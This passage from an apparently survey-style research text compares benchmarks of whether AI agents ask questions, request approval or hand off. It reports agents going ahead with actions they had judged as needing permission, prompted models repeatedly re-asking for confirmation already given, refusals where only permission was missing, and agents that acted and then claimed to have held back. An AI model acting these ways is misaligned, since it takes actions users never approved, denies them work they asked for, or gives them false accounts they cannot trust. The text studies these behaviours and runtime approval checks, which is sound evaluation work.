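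Scoring the choice of expert and the choice of advice separately, then multiplying the results, can select the wrong expert. Suppose one expert has a loss of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while another has a loss of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. But one such method gives an expert with losses $u$ and $v$ a score of $2\sqrt{uv}$, where lower is better. The first expert scores 0.60 and the second 0.40, so the method picks the second because of the first expert's high loss with advice, an option nobody would use.

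Montreuil and colleagues' alternative avoids this mistake, but it improved only slightly on a standard method that scores every pair of expert and source. In a fact-checking test where the advice consisted of retrieved passages, its average cost was 0.576, compared with 0.584 for the standard method.

This second paper improves the theory of handoffs, because a handoff's value depends on both who receives it and what they are told. But in its model the chosen expert always makes the final prediction, so the machine never keeps the task, and authority is left out. Neither paper models approval requests, in which a human permits or forbids a step that the agent would carry out.

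### Questions that mix the moves

Messages often combine a request for information with a request for permission. An example is "Shall I permanently delete atlas-2023, or did you mean atlas-archive?", which the principal can answer in one line. A theory that separates these moves may seem artificial if people and agents don't separate them in practice.

When agents stop to ask something, they often do more than request permission, at least in tests. Pochampally examined 227 cases in which an agent working with simulated tools had stopped to ask something. In 120, the agent asked a simple permission question. In the other 107, it offered an alternative, asked about timing, or combined a permission request with a request for information. The agent received the same reply in every case: "Yes, go ahead with that action."

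| What the agent had asked | Share that then used the tool |
|---|---|
| Permission only | 97.5% |
| Permission and information | 75.0% |
| Which alternative to take | 65.0% |
| When to act | 33.3% |

An agent can therefore combine these moves in one message and still need a separate reply to each. If it asks a mixed question and goes ahead after a simple "yes", it has permission, but it may be guessing when to act or which alternative to choose.

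Combining requests can still save effort. Suppose the folder is unclear and there is a 10% chance that permanent deletion is unacceptable. Assume the same 90% catch rate and a reliable answer about the folder. Asking first and requesting approval afterwards is then worth $0.9 \times 10 - 1 - 2 = 6$. Putting both requests in one message saves an interruption, which raises the value to 7. The agent should then check that the reply covers both points, because a reply such as "The 2023 one" identifies the folder without showing that the principal noticed the word "permanently".

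### When a two-way rule loses nothing

A rule that only decides whether to defer or act works as well as one that also chooses how to defer, provided that the same form of deferral is always best and the rule weighs its drawbacks correctly. One form is always best for a machine that reads handwritten digits, because the only thing it can lack is the right label. The same is true when the principal has set up only one way to get help, such as an emergency line to an administrator.

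The rule also works if the penalty for a handoff is low enough. If handing off to the same administrator had a penalty of 1 instead of 6, it would be worth 9 in all three versions of the Atlas task. It would then tie with asking the question when the folder is unclear, and beat every other move in the other two versions. The penalty can be this low when the task is short and the recipient already knows the situation.

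A simple rule is also easier to teach. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) tested language models on decisions with two possible answers and fixed, known costs for errors and human review. The models' thresholds for escalating varied unpredictably, differing by 38 percentage points between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini. The models made close to optimal decisions when the researchers gave them more time to reason and stated the costs.

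Choosing among three moves is harder because the agent has to diagnose what it lacks. Suppose the three versions of the Atlas task are equally common. An agent that always diagnoses the problem correctly averages 6.7. One that is always wrong, and makes each of the two wrong diagnoses equally often, averages −3.5, mainly because it attempts deletions it can't carry out. An agent has to be right about 74% of the time to do better than one that always hands off, which gets 4.

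## Whether current agents tell the three moves apart

An agent has to know what it lacks to choose well among the three moves. The tests closest to measuring this either leave out one of the moves or count several as the same. They give better evidence on whether models can tell a missing fact from a missing permission than on whether models know when to hand off.

### Missing facts and missing permissions

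Each of the 156 scenarios in Pochampally's DelegationBench gives a model an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Ten models from five families judged every scenario five times, for 7,800 judgments in total.

In one scenario, the user wants "the final report" moved to an archive folder, but two files have that name. The right response is to ask which file the user means. In another, the user asks for generated files to be cleaned up, and the proposed action would permanently delete a thumbnail. The only doubt in this case is whether the user has agreed to a permanent deletion.

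Twelve scenarios deliberately left out a fact, and the ten models asked for it all 600 times. But these scenarios made the gap obvious. In HiL-Bench and the look-or-ask experiments, agents had to discover the gap themselves and often missed it.

To test for permission, Pochampally wrote 48 matched pairs of scenarios, each meant to differ in only one respect. In 12 of the pairs, the difference was whether the user had asked for the action. For example, the same calendar change follows either "Move Project Sync to 3 PM" or a request to review the calendar and report any conflicts. When the user hadn't asked for the action, the share of judgments in favour of acting fell by 78 to 100 percentage points, depending on the model. The facts were the same in both versions, so the models were responding to the lack of permission.

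The models responded less consistently to other features that might call for approval. Making an action irreversible reduced how often they acted by 17 to 63 points, and raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65 points. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference. Some of these figures are unreliable because 13 of the 24 pairs that varied stakes or reversibility also changed something else. When those 13 are excluded, the effect of higher stakes falls from 42 points to 12 for GPT-5.6 Sol and rises from 65 to 100 for Claude Opus 4.8.

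Three computer science students also labelled the scenarios, and the models' choices matched the majority label 51–73% of the time. But matching the label is a poor measure of whether a model can make the distinction. Pochampally wrote a simple rule that checks for phrases suggesting a missing fact, then for risky words, and otherwise acts. Its choices matched the students' label 69% of the time, more often than those of eight of the ten models, yet they changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs (19%). The models' choices changed in the expected direction in 46–71% of pairs.

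The wording of the question mattered too. Pochampally gave each model the same decisions in five equivalent formats. Opus 4.8's rate of acting changed by at most 4 points across formats, while the rate for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, changed by as much as 53 points.

### Judging an action and taking one

A model that recognises that permission is missing may still go ahead when it has the tools. Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools and gave the models a separate response for asking the user. The table shows how often each model asked for permission, first when judging the proposed action and then when acting as an agent.

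| Model | Judging | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 23.4% | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.0% | 0.4% |

Every model asked less often when acting than when judging, but the size of the drop varied widely. Flash-Lite was the most cautious model when judging but among the least cautious when acting.

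The experiment doesn't show what caused the drop. As judges, the models were given a proposed action and a menu that mentioned permission. As agents, they were given neither and had to construct the action themselves, so they could have picked a milder one that needed no approval, such as moving a file to the trash. That probably explains little of the drop, because two reviewers who examined a sample of the tool calls estimated that 94% and 96% of them did what the original proposal would have done. The menu may matter more, since seeing "ask for permission" as an option leads the model to consider whether it might need permission.

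An agent that doesn't ask can still tell the user what it has assumed. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the habits of 18 models on 86 everyday tasks. Most GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions, while Qwen's and Google's models more often filled the gaps without saying so. Stating an assumption is enough when the user can still correct it, as with a draft travel plan, but it doesn't help once the agent has deleted the user's folder.

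Despite the gap between judging and acting, agents apply the idea of permission very well in practice when someone has written the rule down. Pochampally gave three of the models explicit policies, such as one that allows rescheduling a meeting only if every attendee is an employee and the time slot isn't protected. Averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask, the models were right 97.3–100% of the time, and all six of their errors were unnecessary questions. Using working tools, they also made the right decision at all 17 points taken from a retail customer service test.

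A separate study gave models from five families a standing policy and a task. They acted without a required approval in 2 of 600 runs. In the 268 runs where the user refused permission, no model took the forbidden action. So a principal can expect much better results from telling the agent to check before any permanent deletion than from relying on it to work out that it should. Both studies used short, artificial tasks, and a rule may have less influence after an agent has been working for hours.

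### Where the boundary blurs

People don't distinguish asking for information from asking for permission very consistently either. The three students agreed moderately on whether the agent should act or stop, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.543 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). They agreed less on which of the four responses it should choose, with an alpha of 0.437.

The difference between those two figures is small enough to be due to chance. Pochampally's estimate of alpha for the reason for stopping alone was low but very uncertain, between 0.01 and 0.42. The majority chose acting for 69 scenarios, asking permission for 71, requesting a fact for 8 and refusing for 1. When nearly all the reasons are the same, a few disagreements are enough to pull alpha down. A student who agreed with the other two that the agent should stop gave the same reason as them 73–95% of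 the time. The labels therefore don't show that the distinction is meaningless, but eight requests for facts are too few to show that people can apply it reliably.

All eight of those labels were given to scenarios among the 12 that deliberately left out a fact. In three others of those 12, every model asked for the missing fact, but most of the students would have let the agent act. The students may have thought the answer was obvious from the context, or they may not have noticed the gap.

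Models sometimes refuse a task when they only lack permission. Pochampally had two other models read the reasons that three of the tested models gave for their decisions, without seeing the decisions themselves. The reasons matched the decision in 99% of requests for permission and 92% of requests for facts, but only 56% of refusals. In 41 of 146 refusals, the reason was missing permission. The model had identified the problem, but by refusing it gave the user no chance to grant permission.

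Requests also overlap when the agent lacks both a fact and permission, as it did in some cases in one set of tasks. An automatic scorer classified 51 of the replies as requests for permission only, but all of them also named the missing fact. Depending on how one counts such replies, the models were right in 30% to 100% of these cases. Similarly, a plain "yes" often failed to settle the mixed requests described in the previous section. In the 45 cases where an agent didn't act after the yes, it most often asked for more information (20 times) or asked again (14 times).

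DelegationBench has no option for a handoff. When the user's wishes are clear and the model has permission but can't do the job, it has to act anyway, ask for information or approval it doesn't need, or refuse. The results therefore can't show whether agents recognise the limits of their competence.

### Assigning a response to each gap

The Informed Abstention Framework does include handoffs. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that tests and product metrics reward agents for finishing tasks even when they lack the information or authority to do so safely. Under their framework, an agent pauses before such an action, names what is missing and takes a specific step to get it. They distinguish three kinds of gap:

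- A specification gap: the tool needs a value that the user hasn't given, such as which Sarah should get a bonus. The agent asks for that value.
- A verification gap: the agent can't confirm the current state of the system, or whether its last action worked. It runs one limited check, and hands off if the check doesn't settle the matter.
- An authority gap: the action would make a commitment or a major change that the user hasn't explicitly approved. The agent states exactly what it would do and requests approval.

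For the Atlas task, the framework comes close to the three moves. The agent would ask which folder the principal meant, request approval for the permanent deletion, and hand over to the administrator if the storage system's state was still unclear after a second check. It would hand off for lack of skill only if that showed up as something it couldn't verify.

The framework is inconsistent about authority. Its summary table pairs authority gaps with a request for approval, but the later description of what happens after a pause pairs them with a handoff. In the first case, the agent deletes the folder if the principal approves. In the second, a human operator takes over the decision and receives the whole history of the task. The two accounts could be reconciled if the agent requested approval first and handed off only when the user lacked the authority to give it, but Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian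 don't set out such an order.

They tested the framework with seven models on 144 simulated tasks in human resources and computer operations. The agent was supposed to stop in 120 of these because something was missing, and to go ahead in the other 24 because the user had supplied what was needed. The agents worked under three conditions: no policy, a prompt telling them when to pause, and software that checked each tool call before it ran. The software first looked for missing values, then checked the state of the system up to five times. Finally, a separate model read the conversation and judged whether the user had authorised the action.

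Each cell in the table lists safety first, then usability. Safety is the share of the 120 hazardous tasks in which the agent or the software blocked the action. Usability is the share of the 24 safe tasks that the agent completed without unnecessary friction.

| Model | No policy | Prompt | Runtime checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% / 71% | 78% / 79% | 90% / 83% |
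| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% / 25% | 76% / 4% | 91% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% / 54% | 78% / 67% | 88% / 83% |

The prompt made every model safer but left three of them almost useless. GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 safe tasks, down from 19. It and the two Claude models kept asking users to confirm actions the users had already confirmed.

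With the runtime checks, safety rose to about 90% for every model, and usability was at least 75%. The remaining 10% may not all be failures. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian suggest that in some of these tasks the agent refused on its own without calling the tool, so the checks had nothing to block.

The gain in usability is harder to interpret. Checks can stop a tool call but can't make an agent attempt one, yet Opus 4.6 completed 19 of the 24 safe tasks with the checks and only 7 with no policy. Each condition had its own instructions, and their wording may have made the agents more willing to act. The number of safe tasks is also small. GPT-4o's 92% means 22 successes, which is compatible with a true rate from about 74% to 98%. The range should be even wider because the researchers produced all 144 tasks by varying 24 originals.

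The safety score also counts any block as a success, whether the agent then asks a question, requests approval or hands off. It therefore doesn't test the framework's main idea, that each gap calls for a particular response. A third measure comes closer. When an agent with no policy did stop, a language model judged whether it had named the specific thing that was missing. Both Claude models did so about 95% of the time, GPT-4o 80% and Llama 49%. With the runtime checks, the figure was 100% by design, because the failed check identifies what is missing.

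### Tests that merge the moves

Other researchers group the moves together and still get useful results. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a small model to review each action an agent proposes and decide whether to execute it, ask a human or refuse. The "ask" decision covers missing values, ambiguous targets, doubtful authority, irreversible steps and unverified states. In the Atlas task, the choice of folder and the permanent deletion would both lead to "ask".

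If $p_E$ and $p_A$ are the probabilities that the model gives to executing and asking, it calculates

$$q = \frac{p_E}{p_E + p_A}$$

and executes the action when $q$ is at least a threshold $\tau$. Otherwise it asks. If refusing is the most probable decision, it refuses whatever the threshold. Suppose the model gives executing a probability of 0.6, asking 0.3 and refusing 0.1, so that $q$ is about 0.67. The best balance between asking too much and too little came at a threshold of 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system. The reviewer would therefore ask about this action in the password manager and let it through in the ticketing system.

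This is the defer-or-act rule with refusal added. An organisation can make the reviewer more or less cautious by changing one threshold, but that threshold applies to every kind of request. A company that lowers it because its staff are tired of questions about ambiguous file names will also get fewer requests to approve irreversible steps.

On 1,436 test actions, Safety Sentry made the right decision 91% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the models not trained for this task. Safety Sentry stopped to ask on 5% of the actions it should have let through, and let through 5% of those it should have asked about. For Opus 4.7, these error rates were 14% and 15%. Much of the lead probably comes from training Safety Sentry on 7,767 examples that followed the researchers' own labelling rules. On an email service left out of the training, its lead over Opus 4.7 shrank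 from 18 points to less than 5 (85% against 81%).

One experiment isolates permission better than the three labels suggest. Chen and colleagues took actions with a known correct decision and added a note about the user that changed the correct decision. For example, a cautious user might want to confirm a routine change, while a permissive one might have approved such changes in advance. Adding the notes lowered Opus 4.7's accuracy from 73% to 57% and GPT-5.5's from 70% to 52%. The accuracy of Safety Sentry, a small model, fell only from 88% to 87%. The general-purpose models often missed a change in what the user had permitted, even when the note stated it explicitly, but a small model could learn to take it into account.

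When Safety Sentry decides to ask, it also writes the question, which could make clear whether it is asking for a fact or for permission. Chen and colleagues scored only the decisions, so their results don't show how often the questions ask for the right thing.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) merges the moves further by counting both an explicit refusal and a request for clarification as correct whenever an agent shouldn't act. It uses 263 pairs of tasks. The two versions in each pair differ in only one detail, such as a missing value or a broken tool, and the agent should complete one and stop in the other. An agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always stops scores zero.

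The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, the models completed 81% of the tasks they should have completed but stopped on only 59% of those where they should have stopped. Newer models may do considerably better, as they now do on HiL-Bench.

On average, models got 61% of pairs right when a tool was missing or broken, 46% when the action could do disproportionate harm, 40% when information was missing, ambiguous or conflicting, and 33% when the instructions contradicted each other. Roughly, tool problems call for a handoff, potentially harmful actions for an approval request, and information problems for a clarifying question. Agents seem to notice most easily when they lack the means to do something. But the score doesn't depend on which response they chose, so an agent that flatly refused to guess between two folders would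 score as well as one that asked which the user meant.

Liu and colleagues also distinguished what agents did from what they told the user. In 18% of the tasks where they should have stopped, agents didn't take the critical action but also didn't say that they were stopping. These agents made none of the three moves, and the user may not realise that the task needs attention. In 2.6%, agents took the action or delivered the result and then claimed to have held back. For example, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory, which was too late for a clarifying question to save the reservation.

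The four approaches divide up what an agent may lack as follows.

| | Missing fact | Missing permission | Missing ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pochampally | Request a fact | Ask permission | No separate option |
| Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian | Clarify | Request approval or hand off | Hand off, if a check fails |
| Chen and colleagues | Ask | Ask | No separate option |
| Liu and colleagues | Ask or refuse | Ask or refuse | Ask or refuse |

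Merging the moves is reasonable when the purpose is to prevent harm, because the folder is equally safe whether the agent stops to ask a question or to request approval. It also avoids labeling the mixed cases that people disagree about. However, an agent may score high by stopping at the right moments even if it then asks for the wrong thing.

### Why Claude Code stops

These tests all use artificial tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) offers some evidence from real work. It examined 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code and grouped the reasons Claude stopped. The third column compares these reasons with the three moves.

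| Reason for stopping | Share | Closest move |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Usually a clarifying question, sometimes also an approval request |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | None, since these are facts about the system and not about the user's wishes |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Clarifying question |
| To request missing credentials, tokens or access | 12% | None, though supplying them may imply permission |
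| To get approval or confirmation | 11% | Approval request |

Only 24% of the stops, those for vague requests and for approval, clearly fit a single move. Including choices between approaches raises the share to 59%, but in those Claude can be asking for both a preference and permission, as when it offers to either archive or delete a folder.

A third of the stops were for something the user could supply other than a preference or approval. When Claude needs a test result from a machine it can't reach, the user gets the result, much like a lookup, and Claude remains in control throughout. A missing password is a lack of access, not a lack of permission. A user who types it in probably approves of the next step, but not necessarily of everything the password makes possible.

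None of the listed reasons is a handoff. In Claude Code, the user is usually the only person available, so Claude may have nobody else to hand the task to. Handoffs could also be among the 8% of stops that the list doesn't cover. However, in 7% of the cases where users interrupted Claude, they did so to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the code.

Claude itself read each stop in context and grouped similar reasons together, and Anthropic's researchers then merged some groups and edited their names. To protect users' privacy, the researchers couldn't check the underlying conversations by hand. The boundaries between the groups are probably rough, since the students often disagreed about the reason for stopping even in short, clearly written scenarios. The 11% probably doesn't include approvals given through Claude Code's own permission prompts, because those appear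 in the middle of a turn and wouldn't count as stops. The figures also don't show whether the stops were necessary. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that it stops more when it has more reason to, but some of its questions may still have been needless.

### Separate channels for each move

Software could reduce this confusion for agents and users by giving each move its own message type. The type could also determine what happens if nobody replies. If questions and approval requests both arrive as plain text, a program has to interpret the wording to apply the right default.

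The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, separates the moves only in part. In June 2025 it added elicitation, which lets a tool's server ask the user for information. The user may provide it, decline or dismiss the request. Elicitation suits requests for a missing fact. The protocol also recommends that a human be able to refuse tool calls, but it leaves the design of that approval step to each application.

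Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard that Google introduced in 2025 for communication between agents, uses states to show where a task stands. Its 2025 versions included "input-required" and "auth-required". The "auth-required" state is for authentication, such as a missing login, rather than for permission to act. A question about which folder to delete and a request to approve the deletion would therefore both put the task in "input-required". A2A also had no dedicated message for handing a task to a person, though the CHAP proposal includes one.

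The runtime checks in *Designing for Doubt* show how a separate channel can work without relying on the agent's judgment. The software labels a call with a missing value differently from one that lacks authorisation, because a different check has failed. An application could display a form for the first label, and the exact action with yes and no buttons for the second. This works best for gaps that a program can detect, such as an empty field. If an agent is deleting a folder and fills in the wrong one, the check for missing values passes, and the user may see only a request to approve the deletion.
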